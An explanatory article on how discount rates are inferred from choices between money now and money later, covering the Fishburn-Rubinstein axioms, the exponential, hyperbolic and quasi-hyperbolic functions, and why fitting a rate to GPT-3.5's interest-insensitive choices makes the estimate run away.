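# When language model choices can be used to estimate a time-discount rate

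## How does a choice between money now and money later reveal a discount rate?

A discount rate (ρ) is the yearly rate at which the value of a future reward shrinks. Somebody with a high rate wants a lot of extra money to wait, while somebody with a rate of zero values $100 next year as much as $100 today. Economists use the rate to explain saving and borrowing, and psychologists study the same thing as delay discounting. The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* (Keidel, Rramani et al., 2021) reports that people who discount steeply borrow more on their credit cards and are less likely to check their blood pressure.

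Researchers can't observe a discount rate directly, so they infer it from choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. In recent years they have put the same choices to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023), an early study, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### The choice task and the switching point

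Each question pairs a smaller-sooner option with a larger-later one, such as $100 now or $103 in a year. The researcher holds the dates and the sooner sum fixed and raises the later sum step by step. When both sums are $100, waiting earns nothing, and almost everyone takes the money now. As the later sum grows, people switch to it, and more patient people switch at smaller sums. The sum at which a chooser switches is the switching point. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Time Preferences* that a chooser should in principle have only one switching point, because a person who will wait for $105 ought also to wait for $106.

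Suppose the switching point is $105. To this chooser $105 in a year is worth the same as $100 today, so each dollar due in a year is worth 100/105 of a dollar now, or about 95.2 cents. That fraction is the discount factor, and the discount rate follows from it:

discount factor = 1/(1 + ρ) = 100/105 ≈ 0.952, so ρ = 0.05, or 5% a year.

The two sums and their dates imply an offered interest rate (i), which is the yearly return for waiting. An offer of $110 in a year against $100 now has an i of 10%. For a gap of d months, the later sum equals the sooner sum multiplied by (1 + i)^(d/12). Our chooser takes the later option when i is above 5% and the sooner one when i is below 5%, so the switching point is where i equals the chooser's own rate, ρ. If the later sum rises in one-dollar steps, the choices give only a range for ρ. A chooser who refuses $104 in a year but accepts $105 has a ρ between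 4% and 5%.

Definitions of the discount rate vary. Cohen and colleagues use minus the natural logarithm of the discount factor, which gives 4.9% for the same chooser. The difference is trivial at this level but not at high rates. A rate that Goli and Singh would report as 200% is about 110% under the logarithmic definition.

Inferring a discount rate from a switching point also requires assumptions about money. *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024) gives the example of a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. The person may dislike waiting, but may also enjoy a second apple less than the first. An analyst who ignores the second explanation will overestimate the person's impatience. Because people need not spend a payment on the day it arrives, Cohen and colleagues treat the switching point as a required rate of return, which is not necessarily a preference. Most studies set both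 problems aside and treat each extra dollar as worth the same as the last.

### Three discount functions

A switching point at one delay shows only how much the chooser discounts money at that delay. To predict the same chooser's answers at other delays, we need a discount function, which gives today's value of one dollar due in t years. Three discount functions are in common use.

The exponential function takes off the same percentage for every year of delay. The hyperbolic function, which psychologists favour, has a parameter k in place of ρ and takes off a larger percentage per year in the near future than in the far future. The quasi-hyperbolic function discounts exponentially but also multiplies every delayed amount by a penalty β below one. Laibson used this kind of discounting in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* to explain why consumers might want to tie up their own savings.

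Each function in the table has the chooser switch at $105 after one year, and the table lists the sums that would match $100 now at other delays. In the quasi-hyperbolic case, β is 0.97, so ρ is 1.85%.

| Function | Value today of $1 due in t years | One month | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1/(1 + ρ)^t | $100.41 | $105.00 | $127.63 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | $100.42 | $105.00 | $125.00 |
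| Quasi-hyperbolic | β/(1 + ρ)^t, for t above zero | $103.25 | $105.00 | $112.99 |

Converting each sum into a yearly return makes the shapes of the three functions easier to see. The exponential chooser requires a 5% return at every delay. The hyperbolic chooser's required return falls slightly, from 5.1% at one month to 4.6% at five years. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser's starts at about 47% at one month, because this chooser wants about three dollars extra for any delay, however short, and three dollars in one month is a high yearly return. It falls to 5% at one year and 2.5% at five. A researcher who asked this chooser only about one-month delays, and assumed an exponential function, would report that the chooser is very impatient.

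The exponential and hyperbolic functions are hard to tell apart at low rates but differ widely at high ones. If a chooser requires at least $200 in a year to give up $100 now, the required sum in five years would be $3,200 under the exponential function and $600 under the hyperbolic one. Rates this high occur in work on language models, so the choice of function matters more there than the $105 example suggests.

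The functions also predict different choices when both dates move back by the same amount. A quasi-hyperbolic chooser offered $100 now or $103 in a month takes the $100, because they need $103.25 to wait. Offered $100 in twelve months or $103 in thirteen, they take the $103. Neither option is immediate, so the penalty applies to both, and an extra 15 cents would have been enough to make them wait. The exponential chooser takes the $103 both times. Many studies therefore include a front-end delay, a wait before the sooner option, in every question. Goli and Singh set the sooner payment one month ahead throughout, which removes any premium on immediate money from the comparison.

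### Putting the question to a language model

A person usually answers each question once, but a language model can answer the same question a hundred times, and its answers may differ. This is because the model produces a probability for each possible next word, and the software then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. When it is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely word. At higher values, it picks less likely words more often.

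Goli and Singh left the temperature at its default of 1, on a scale from 0 to 2. In their opening message, which began "Assuming you are a survey participant and you are paid in tokens", they told the model to reply only with option (1) or (2). The model sometimes replied that it was an AI and had no preferences, so they wrote its first reply for it, a sentence agreeing to take part, before asking it to choose between, for instance, 1,000 tokens in one month and 1,004 in two. The choices they sampled are therefore conditional on that scripted agreement.

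They varied the gap between the two dates over nine values, from one month to three years, and the interest rate over seven, from 5% to 200%. They ran each of the 63 combinations in 22 languages. GPT-3.5 answered each resulting question 100 times, for 138,600 answers in all. GPT-4, which cost about thirty times as much, answered each ten times. They started a new conversation for every answer, so the model had no record of earlier questions. They also swapped the order of the two options in half the trials, because models tend to favour whichever comes first.

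*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) puts two questions about dated payments in one message and instructs the model to treat them as completely separate. The second offers $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. The model still generates its second answer from text that includes the first question and its answer, so agreement between the two answers could come from a stable tendency or from copying. Asking each question in a fresh conversation rules out copying.

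The share of later choices across repeats estimates the probability that the model chooses the later option, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports its results in this form. Plotted against the return for waiting, this probability should form a curve that rises from near zero when the return is low to near one when it is high. The offer at which the curve crosses one half replaces the single switching point. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of repeats. If the true probability is one half, ten answers will quite often give a share as low as 30% or as high as 70%, while a hundred will mostly give a share between 40% and 60%.

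### Stand-in or agent

Researchers ask models these questions for two purposes. The first is to learn whether a model can stand in for human respondents in market research, which is what Goli and Singh wanted to know. For that use, the right answer is the one people would give, so human discount rates are the benchmark. The model should also reproduce people's inconsistencies, including an unusually strong preference for immediate money.

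*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) studies models as economic agents in their own right. Its prompt begins "You're making a choice for a user" and offers $100 right now or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, with each question repeated 20 times. A weakness for immediate money would hurt the user, and matching the average person's choices would not help a user who is more patient than average. The model's own tendency matters most when the user has given no instructions, and users often cannot give good ones. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), in which AI agents chose among lotteries on people's behalf, attributes misalignment partly to people's inability to put their preferences fully into words.

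In practice, studies mix these purposes. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) studies AI assistants but compares them with a sample of human decision-makers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by the concern that models will make high-stakes decisions with long-run effects, and it also compares the fitted rates with human ones. The answers alone do not show what a study has measured. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes a model's own attitudes, if it has any, from those it adopts by imitating its users or guessing what they want. It warns that hypothetical questions about money are especially likely to elicit adopted attitudes, because the training text contains so many human experiments on the subject.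 That warning concerns risk, but experiments offering sums of money at different dates are just as common in the literature.

### A rate comes out whatever goes in

Whatever a study's purpose, a fitting routine turns the shares into a rate. Fish and colleagues' routine tries every rate from 0% to 20% in steps of 0.1 percentage points. For each rate, it draws the curve that a perfectly consistent chooser would produce, which is zero up to the switching point and one beyond it. It then keeps the rate whose curve is closest to the model's. Goli and Singh instead look for the values of ρ and a noise parameter (μ) that make the observed choices most probable, where μ measures how weakly the choices respond to differences in value.

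If the choices came from coin tosses, the share of later choices would be about one half at every sum, and its average distance from any candidate curve would also be about one half. All the rates would fit equally badly, and sampling noise would determine which one the routine returns. Goli and Singh's method would estimate a very large μ, so ρ would have almost no effect on the predicted choices, but the software would still print a value for ρ.

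Suppose a chooser looks only at the dates and always picks the sooner sum. In the one-year questions that Fish and colleagues ask, the later sum is never more than $120. A discount rate at the top of their range predicts this chooser's answers almost exactly, so the estimation routine returns roughly 20% with a nearly perfect fit, even though the chooser would also have turned down a later sum of a million dollars.

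Because a best fit can still be a poor one, Fish and colleagues publish each rate with a reliability score equal to one minus the distance. The coin-tosser would stand out with a score of about a half, but the date-only chooser would not, because it would score close to one.

Screens used in research on people have the same gap. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* describes the practice of excluding anyone whose answers to a common 27-choice questionnaire are less than 80% consistent with a single rate. *Waiting for it*, an online study, added catch trials such as $10 today or $5 in two weeks, and dropped 16 of its 152 participants for failing one or for seeming to answer at random. Someone who always takes the sooner option would pass both the consistency check and this catch trial. This may do little harm with people, since few of them ignore the sums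 altogether. But Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5 ignored the sums whenever the dates differed, so before fitting a rate to a language model's choices, the researcher has to raise the return for waiting and check whether the choices change.

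## Which conditions must choices meet before a discount rate can be estimated?

Responding to the return for waiting is only one of the conditions. Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982) worked out the standard list of five conditions, or axioms, that a person's choices between dated payments must meet for a discounting formula to reproduce every choice. All five concern which option the person takes, so a researcher can test them before choosing a formula.

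### Five conditions and the questions that test them

The table follows the version of the axioms in *Choice Over Time* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007), a survey of the field. The last column gives answers that would count against each condition.

| Condition | Questions | Answers that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive ordering: the chooser can compare any two options, and the comparisons never run in a circle | $100 now or $110 in six months? $110 in six months or $121 in a year? $100 now or $121 in a year? | $100, then $110, then $121 |
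| More money is better at any given date | $100 now or $110 in a year? $100 now or $120 in a year? | $110, then $100 |
| Sooner is better for any given sum | $100 now or $110 in a year? $100 now or $110 in two years? | $100, then $110 |
| Continuity: a tiny change in a sum or date never makes an option's worth jump | One cent now or $1 million in a year? Nothing now or $1 million in a year? | The cent, then the million |
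| Stationarity: moving both dates by the same amount leaves the choice unchanged | €100 today or €110 in a week? €100 in ten weeks or €110 in eleven weeks? | €100, then €110 |

The circle in the first row could come from somebody who wants $12 extra for any six-month wait but only $20 extra for a full year. Each answer looks reasonable alone, but no list of present values can reproduce all three. Manzini and Mariotti describe a model by Ok and Masatlioglu that could reproduce them, because it assigns a discount factor to each pair of dates instead of using present values.

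Completeness is harder to test, since most prompts demand an answer. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, questions about money and counted "it depends" as a possible reply. Only 0.15% of the replies fell into that category. This low rate shows that the model will answer, but not that it would give the same answer again.

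The answers in the second row contradict a preference for more money only if we also assume transitivity. Suppose a chooser prefers $110 in a year to $100 now. If they also prefer $120 in a year to $110 in a year, transitivity requires them to prefer $120 in a year to $100 now. The same argument works for any delay and any pair of later sums, so it implies monotonicity in the interest rate, which means that a higher offered rate never makes the later option less attractive when the delay is fixed. A researcher could instead ask for a choice between $110 and $120 on the same date, but a chooser can pick $120 there and still ignore the sums whenever the dates differ.

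The continuity axiom rules out such a date-only chooser. Someone who always takes the earlier payment can have a transitive ordering, prefer more money on any one date and prefer each sum sooner. But they would choose any positive sum today over $1 million next year, and would not choose nothing today over it, so the value of an immediate payment drops abruptly when the payment reaches zero. No finite set of questions can prove this discontinuity, because the chooser in the table might switch to the later payment at half a cent.

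A researcher can lower the sooner sum to find where the chooser switches to the later one. If continuity and the other conditions hold, the switch happens at some sum above zero. Raising the later sum instead may never produce a switch, even when the conditions hold. For example, if no amount of money is worth more than twice as much to the chooser as $100, and the delay cuts value by more than half, the chooser will take $100 now over any later sum. Choosing a cent now over an enormous later sum is therefore stronger evidence that the chooser considers only the dates than choosing $100 now over the same later sum.

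The stationarity questions come from *Intertemporal preferences*, a set of lecture slides on the University of Helsinki's website. No constant discount rate can lead someone to choose €100 in the first question and €110 in the second, because a ten-week postponement shrinks the value of both options by the same proportion. Both questions concern what the chooser wants today. Manzini and Mariotti point out that the usual term for this pattern, "preference reversal", wrongly suggests that the chooser changed their mind over time.

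### What a researcher gains from each condition

If choices meet the first four conditions, a researcher can give every dated payment a score that rises with the sum and falls with the delay, such that the chooser always takes the option with the higher score. These scores are enough to predict choices and to find the sum today that the chooser values as much as a later payment. But they may not yield a discount function, because the effect of a delay may depend on the sum. For example, a hyperbolic chooser whose k is 5% for $100, 2.5% for $200, and so on in inverse proportion to the sum meets all four conditions. Yet no single set of discount factors by date fits this chooser's choices for every sum, whatever value we assign to each amount of money.

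A discount function requires the sum and the date to be separable, which means that an option's score is the value of the sum multiplied by a factor for the delay. Fishburn and Rubinstein used a condition called Thomsen separability, which concerns exact indifference, so testing it requires three switching points. Suppose a chooser is indifferent between $100 now and $105 in a year, and also between $95.45 now and $105 in two years. The condition then requires indifference between $95.45 in one year and $100 in two. It is logically much weaker than stationarity, but Manzini and Mariotti don't find it much more compelling on reflection.

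An ordinary hyperbolic chooser with a k of 5% gives those three answers and so passes, but fails stationarity. They choose $100 now over $104.90 in a year, because they need $105 to wait. But they choose $104.90 in two years over $100 in one, because they need only $104.76 to wait the extra year. A researcher can estimate their discount function delay by delay, but no single ρ fits all their choices.

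Adding stationarity to the first four conditions gives the exponential function, which has a constant discount factor. Stationarity is also the condition with the least support. Manzini and Mariotti quote Fishburn and Rubinstein as saying that they "know of no persuasive argument for stationarity as a psychologically viable assumption". Psychologists have long reported that people tend to violate it, according to *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, a paper on whether rational people ought to satisfy it. When choices violate stationarity, a researcher can't estimate a single discount rate but still has a usable description of the choices. Violations of transitivity are much worse, because then there are no scores to discount.

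### Why all five conditions leave the rate open

A chooser who meets all five conditions has a constant discount factor, but the choices don't determine its value. The score of x dollars in t years is u(x) × F^t, where F is the discount factor and u(x) is the value of x dollars on the day they arrive. Raising every score to the same positive power p leaves every choice unchanged, because the larger of two positive numbers stays larger. The new score is u(x)^p × (F^p)^t, which is also a discounting formula, with u(x)^p in place of u(x) and F^p in place of F.

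Benoît and Ok (2007), in *Delay aversion*, show that raising any discount factor α to the power ln β/ln α turns it into any other factor β. Every row in the next table describes the same chooser, who would swap $100 now for $105 in a year.

| Value of x dollars | Discount factor | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.907 | 10.25% |
| x | 0.952 | 5% |
| √x | 0.976 | 2.47% |
| x^0.1 | 0.995 | 0.49% |

The proof in *Intertemporal preferences* helps explain why the same choices can fit different discount factors. Suppose a chooser values $100 a year from now the same as $95.24 today, $95.24 a year from now the same as $90.70 today, and so on. The chooser's answers give us these sums. To fit a discounting formula to them, a theorist assigns $100 a value of 1 and multiplies by the discount factor for each successive sum. With a factor of 0.9, the values of $100, $95.24 and $90.70 are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. With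 a factor of 0.5, they are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The second set fits the answers just as well, though it implies that losing less than $5 halves the value of the money, which is a strange way to value money.

The formula can even be rewritten without a discount factor. Manzini and Mariotti do this by taking logarithms and rescaling, which leaves the value of the sum of money minus the length of the delay. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), for example, fits a score that is linear in the sum and the delay to people's choices between dated payments. It can interpret the estimates as a discount factor only by assuming a particular utility function for money.

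Researchers can still compare choosers without solving this problem. If one language model needs $120 in a year to give up $100 now and another needs $105, the first needs more money to wait, however each values money. We can say that the first also has a higher ρ only if we assume that both value money in the same way. Benoît and Ok report that every experimental study they knew of that had estimated personal discount rates made this assumption about its subjects.

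Questions about more than one payment can identify the discount factor. Raising the value function and the discount factor to the same power doesn't change choices between single payments, but it can change choices involving several payments because their values are added. For example, a chooser with linear value and a ρ of 5% and one with square-root value and a ρ of 2.47% are both indifferent between $100 now and $105 in a year. If they were offered both payments together, the linear chooser would consider $200 today equally good, while the square-root chooser would need $400. The square-root chooser needs more because they get less from each extra dollar that arrives on the same day. This assumes that the chooser values each date's money separately and then adds the values, a condition that questions about single payments don't test.

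### How the value of money changes the estimate

With single payments, the researcher has to assume or measure the value of money before calculating a rate. Suppose that value really is the square root of the sum, and that the chooser's true rate is 5% a year, continuously compounded, so that a delay of t years multiplies value by e^(−0.05t). The switching point against $100 now is the sum y in one year that satisfies

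√100 = √y × e^(−0.05), so √y = 10.51 and y = $110.52.

A researcher who treats every dollar as worth the same takes the logarithm of 110.52/100 and reports a rate of 10%, twice the true rate. Under the yearly definition of ρ, the true rate is 5.1% and the reported rate is 10.5%. Asking about longer delays doesn't expose the mistake, because the switching point at five years is $164.87, which also implies 10% a year. The choices satisfy stationarity even though the estimate is wrong.

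Several language model studies assume that value is linear in the reward. Rios-Sialer and colleagues define an option's value as its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on its date. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offers models a choice between $1,000 now and larger sums after one to 60 months. It finds the later sum at which each model is indifferent and uses the reciprocal of that sum as the discount curve. If value were the square root of money, that curve would be the square of the true one.

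The assumption can change the estimate considerably at the rates these studies find. Goli and Singh estimated a ρ of about 119% for GPT-4 when they asked in English about US dollars, against 4% to 30% in comparable human studies. If the value of money were the square root of the amount, the same answers would imply a rate of 48%, and if it were the cube root, 30%. The same correction would also lower the human estimates, so these figures don't show that GPT-4 is as patient as people. But it is wrong to compare an uncorrected model estimate with a human benchmark that has been corrected for the value of money.

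*Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) jointly estimated how adults in Denmark valued money and discounted the future, using their choices between lotteries and between dated payments. Lottery choices reveal how a person values money. For example, someone who values money by its square root would be indifferent between $25 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, because √25 and half of √100 are both 5. If the lottery choices show that value is a square root, a researcher can infer a discount rate of 5% from the $110.52 in our example. The Danish participants were generally averse to risk, and the joint estimates of their discount rates were significantly lower than those in earlier studies.

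Researchers disagree about whether lottery choices measure the value of money that applies to choices over time. Cheung contrasts the lottery method with later experiments that measured this value directly from choices over time and found it close to linear. That evidence suggests that the lottery method overcorrects and that the simple calculation from the switching point is nearly right. A researcher who uses lotteries to correct a language model's discount rate faces the same problem, and must also show that the model's lottery choices meet their own conditions. I am inclined to trust a corrected rate less than the switching points used to calculate it.

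### Changing the size of the sums

An easier check is to multiply both sums by the same number and repeat the question. For example, $100 now or $110 in a year can become $10 or $11, then $1,000 or $1,100, with the offered interest rate still 10%. If each dollar is worth the same as the last, the chooser should give the same answer at every size. If the answers differ, the linear assumption is wrong, and a rate estimated from one size of payment may not apply to another.

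People often fail this check. They tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, a pattern covered in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), the standard review of the human evidence. This pattern can occur without breaking any of the five axioms. A chooser with a constant discount factor will show it if a 10% increase in a sum raises its value by a greater proportion when the sum is large.

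Passing the check doesn't establish that value is linear. With square-root value, a chooser who needs $110.52 to give up $100 also needs $1,105.20 to give up $1,000, so the implied rate is 10% at both sizes. The same holds for any other power. The check can rule out many ways of valuing money, but it can't show which row of the table above is correct, so the discount rate remains unsettled.

Goli and Singh couldn't test whether the model's required return depends on the size of the payment, because the sooner sum in their main data was always 1,000 tokens. Mráz and Shenk's design does allow this test. They multiplied both sums by eight factors from 0.3 to 8, so that $100 or $110 also appeared as $30 or $33 and as $800 or $880. But they then pooled the sizes to calculate one threshold for each delay, so their thresholds can't show an effect of size. *Sparks of Rationality* used later sums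 of about $25, $55 and $85, and in each group the sooner sum ranged from a little over 40% of the later one to about 95%. That would also permit the test, provided the model's choices respond sensibly to the return for waiting.

### Conditions for answers that vary between samples

The axioms describe a chooser who always gives the same answer to the same question. A language model's answers vary, so the conditions have to apply to its choice probabilities. Transitivity, for example, means that if the model usually chooses A over B and usually chooses B over C, it should usually choose A over C. The preference for sooner payment means that a longer wait for the later sum should never make the model more likely to choose it.

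Stationarity needs more care because its implications for choice probabilities depend on how noise enters the choice. In Goli and Singh's random utility model, the probability depends on the ratio of the two options' present values. Delaying both options by the same amount shrinks both values by the same proportion, so the probability shouldn't change. Other models use the difference between the values, which gets smaller as both options are delayed. Suppose a chooser with a ρ of 5% faces $100 now or $110 in a year and, given the noise, waits 72% of the time. If both options are delayed by ten years, a model based on differences predicts that the chooser will wait only 64% of the time, even though the discount rate is constant. Both kinds of model predict that the majority choice will stay the same, so a change of majority is a safer sign that stationarity has failed than a change in probability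 alone.

Random variation doesn't reveal the value of money either. In Goli and Singh's model, the log odds of choosing the later option are

(1/μ) × [ln(later sum/sooner sum) − (d/12) × ln(1 + ρ)],

where d is the gap in months and μ is the noise parameter. Now suppose that the choices really come from square-root value, a continuously compounded rate of 5% and a μ of 0.1. The formula fits them perfectly with a rate of 10% and a μ of 0.2. Since both descriptions give every answer the same probability, collecting more answers to the same kind of question can't separate them.

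Goli and Singh give a formal condition for how choices respond to the return. They call a random utility function "proper" if, for any two dates and any sooner sum, the probability of choosing the later option increases with the later sum. This is stricter than monotonicity in the interest rate, which requires only that the probability never falls as the rate rises. A model that chooses by date alone and always takes the sooner option satisfies monotonicity but isn't proper.

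The condition is necessary because exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting all imply it. Under each, a larger payment is worth more than a smaller one at the same delay. If the probability of choosing the later sum rises and falls as that sum grows, there may be several switching points or none. Mráz and Shenk found that choices could be locally non-monotone, and used an averaging method that doesn't require a single switching point. They tested later sums from one to 100 times the immediate sum, and converted the average share of immediate choices at each delay into an indifference multiplier on a logarithmic scale. This method would give even choices made by coin toss a multiplier of 10, which is halfway between 1 and 100 on that scale.

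Being proper is not sufficient, though. For example, a model might become more likely to wait as the later sum grows, with the probability passing one half at $150 against $100 now, however long the delay. This model is proper but ignores time. Its switching point implies a yearly rate of nearly 13,000% for a one-month wait and 8.4% for a five-year wait, and a fitting routine would return a rate somewhere in between. A hyperbolic chooser is also proper but has no single rate. The definition also sets no minimum for how much the probability must rise. A model whose chance of waiting rises from 10% to 30% over the whole range of offers satisfies the definition over that range but never reaches a switching point, so any rate the software reports comes from extending the curve beyond the data. Even so, GPT-3.5 fails the condition.

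## What goes wrong when choices ignore the interest rate?

Before fitting any discount rates, Goli and Singh (2024) noticed in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* that GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and that this share hardly changed as the offered interest rate rose from 5% to 200%. This led them to define a proper random utility function, in which the chance of waiting rises with the later sum, and to test whether GPT-3.5's choices fit one. They concluded that the choices don't, and they estimated rates only for GPT-4.

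The later sum offered against 1,000 tokens in one month ranged from 1,004 tokens (one extra month at 5%) to 27,000 tokens (three extra years at 200%). With a one-year gap, it ranged from 1,050 to 3,000. GPT-3.5 gave 138,600 answers, so sampling error is too small to hide a response to the interest rate of any practical size.

### Measuring the flat response

Goli and Singh tested the pattern with a regression that predicts the choice from the gap between the two sums. They included a fixed effect for each combination of language and delay, so the regression compares only questions in the same language with the same wait. Widening the gap by 1,000 tokens raised the chance of choosing the later option by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, raising the interest rate from 5% to 200% on a one-year wait would add only about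 0.6 percentage points to the later share.

The baselines matter because interest compounds, so the longest waits have the largest gaps between the sums. GPT-3.5 also tended to choose the later option less often when the wait was longer. Without baselines, the regression therefore mixed up the effect of money with the effect of delay. Its coefficient was −0.009 and statistically significant, as if more money made GPT-3.5 less likely to wait. The negative effect disappeared once the regression compared equal waits.

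The regression can miss a response to the interest rate at short delays. With a one-month delay, the later sum rises only from 1,004 to 1,096 tokens, so even a strong response would barely change the coefficient. A plot of the share of choices for the later sum against the interest rate is better evidence because it weights every delay equally. Goli and Singh also drew that plot, and the line for GPT-3.5 is close to flat.

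GPT-3.5's choices did depend somewhat on the sums, though. In another regression, baselines for the nine delays and the language group explained 5.0% of the variation in choices. Separate baselines for all 63 combinations of delay and interest rate raised this to 5.9%, while sampling noise alone would have added only about 0.04 percentage points. The increase implies that, at a given delay, the share of later choices typically differed by about four percentage points between interest rates. Since that share did not rise with the rate overall, GPT-3.5 may have responded to particular numbers in the questions without treating them as returns.

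### Did GPT-3.5 choose by date?

Goli and Singh describe GPT-3.5's choices as lexicographic, meaning that it decided by date alone unless the dates were the same. To check that it compared the sums when the dates matched, they offered it 1,000 tokens or a larger sum in the same month. The larger sums ranged from 1,041 to 7,376 tokens, and the shared date was two to 25 months away. GPT-3.5 chose the larger sum in 74% of 107,800 answers, and did so more often when the difference was bigger.

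Noise alone can't produce both results. If GPT-3.5's answers were too erratic to depend on money, it would have taken the larger sum about half the time when the dates matched. A habit of picking whichever option is listed first can't produce them either, because the main experiment listed the later option first in half the trials, so GPT-3.5 would have chosen the later option 50% of the time. A habit of picking the smaller or rounder number could explain why GPT-3.5 favoured 1,000 tokens in the main experiment, but not why it usually rejected the same sum when the dates matched.

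A date rule mixed with a lot of guessing fits better. A chooser that guesses on 44% of the questions and otherwise takes the earlier payment would choose the later payment 22% of the time, since half of its guesses would fall there. If it guesses equally often when both payments fall on the same date, and otherwise takes the larger sum, it would choose the larger sum 78% of the time, which is close to GPT-3.5's 74%.

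The same-date answers also look more like guessing than difficulty telling similar sums apart. According to the fitted regression line, GPT-3.5 chose 1,041 tokens over 1,000 about 71% of the time, and 7,376 over 1,000 only about 79% of the time. In Goli and Singh's choice model, the noise parameter μ must be about 0.04 to match the 71% and about 1.5 to match the 79%. No single value of μ fits both, even though these questions involve no waiting.

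The experiment can't distinguish lexicographic choice from a very high discount rate. Someone with a ρ of 1,000% would also refuse every offer up to 200% and, with the same amount of guessing, would produce the same flat 22%. GPT-3.5 ignored returns of up to 200%, but a much larger sum might have changed its choices. At a one-month gap, it could earn at most 96 tokens by waiting. A choice between one token in a month and a million in two months would distinguish the two explanations.

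An attraction to the words "one month" would also look the same as a preference for the earlier date, because the sooner payment was one month away in every question and the same-date test never used a date of one month. Placing the sooner payment six months away in some questions would have distinguished the two.

### How the estimate runs away

A researcher who skipped these checks could still fit a discount rate to GPT-3.5's answers. Goli and Singh took their choice model from Andersen and colleagues and from earlier work on lotteries by Holt and Laury. In this model, the log odds of choosing the sooner option, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the later option, are

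(d/12μ) × ln((1 + ρ)/(1 + i)) = (d/12) × [ln(1 + ρ)/μ − (1/μ) × ln(1 + i)],

where d is the gap in months.

On the right-hand side, the response to the interest rate gives 1/μ, and the general tendency to choose the sooner option gives ln(1 + ρ)/μ. Dividing the general tendency by the response gives ln(1 + ρ), which determines ρ. When choices ignore the interest rate, the response is zero, so the division is undefined and ρ can't be recovered.

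With a one-year gap and a later share of 22%, the log odds of choosing sooner are ln(0.78/0.22), or about 1.27. If the response to the interest rate is very small, the model can match this with any pair of ρ and μ for which ln(1 + ρ) = 1.27 × μ. The table shows three such pairs and the later share each predicts at the two ends of the grid.

| μ | ρ | Later share at i = 5% | Later share at i = 200% |
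|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255% | 22.8% | 45.8% |
| 5 | 56,000% | 22.2% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 31 million % | 22.1% | 23.9% |

The curve with a μ of 1 is too steep for choices that stay at 22%, and the curves with a μ of 5 and 10 are progressively flatter. If the share were exactly 22% at every interest rate, raising μ and ρ together would always improve the fit, so no finite ρ would fit best. The software stops when the improvements fall below a threshold or when it reaches a limit set in the code, so the ρ it reports depends on where it started and when it stopped.

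If choices ignore the interest rate at each delay, the best estimate of 1/μ is still zero when all nine delays are used together, because every delay appeared equally often with every rate. The fitted model would also be wrong about the effect of delay. Its log odds are proportional to the delay, so if it predicts that the later option is chosen 22% of the time at one year, it must predict 47% at one month and 2% at three years.

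The hyperbolic function fails differently. With payments one month and thirteen months away, even an infinite k makes a token in one month worth only 13 times as much as a token in thirteen months. The hyperbolic model therefore can't keep the later share at 22% while μ grows without limit. If it matches 22% near a zero interest rate, it must predict at least 33% at an interest rate of 200%. Fitting it to flat data would push k toward infinity and still leave a visible misfit.

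A tiny change in the data can also move the exponential estimate from one extreme to the other. With the log odds at 1.27 and a response of 0.02, 1 + ρ is roughly e^63, a number with 28 digits. A response of −0.02 makes it roughly e^−63, so ρ is almost −100%, which would mean giving up nearly everything now for a tiny amount next year. Requiring μ to be positive rules out the negative rate but not the huge positive one.

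This is the statistical problem of dividing by an uncertain number that may be zero. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, explains that the limits for a ratio are unbounded when the denominator isn't significantly different from zero. The coefficient on GPT-3.5's reward gap, which plays much the same role as 1/μ, was about one standard error from zero. A valid confidence interval for GPT-3.5's discount rate would therefore have no upper limit.

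Software often prints a finite interval anyway. *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay* (Carson and Czajkowski, 2019) examines the same problem in another field, where economists divide the effect of a product's feature by the effect of its price. In the paper's example, the numerator and denominator are both 1, each with a standard error of 0.51. The delta method, the usual approximation, gives an interval from 0 to 2 for the ratio, while a method that allows for a denominator near zero gives no upper limit. The paper cites a rule that the delta method is adequate only when the denominator is at least 8.75 times its standard error.

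Carson and Czajkowski recommend forcing the denominator to be positive. This keeps the standard error finite, but they warn that the estimate can still be extremely large when choices hardly respond to price. The same applies to discount rates, so a positive μ and a finite standard error don't show that the choices contain enough information to estimate ρ.

How the estimate fails also depends on where the choice model puts the randomness. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, examined models that add a random error to the value of each option. When both payments are in the future, a very high ρ shrinks both values almost to nothing, so the errors largely determine the choice and the chance of choosing the later payment rises back toward one half. For 1,000 tokens in one month against 1,050 in thirteen months, the rise begins at a ρ of 1,265%. With the noise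 held constant, two different rates can then predict the same share of later choices, and there is a limit to how impatient the estimate can be. If the software also estimates the noise, choices that ignore the interest rate can still push ρ upward while the estimated noise shrinks.

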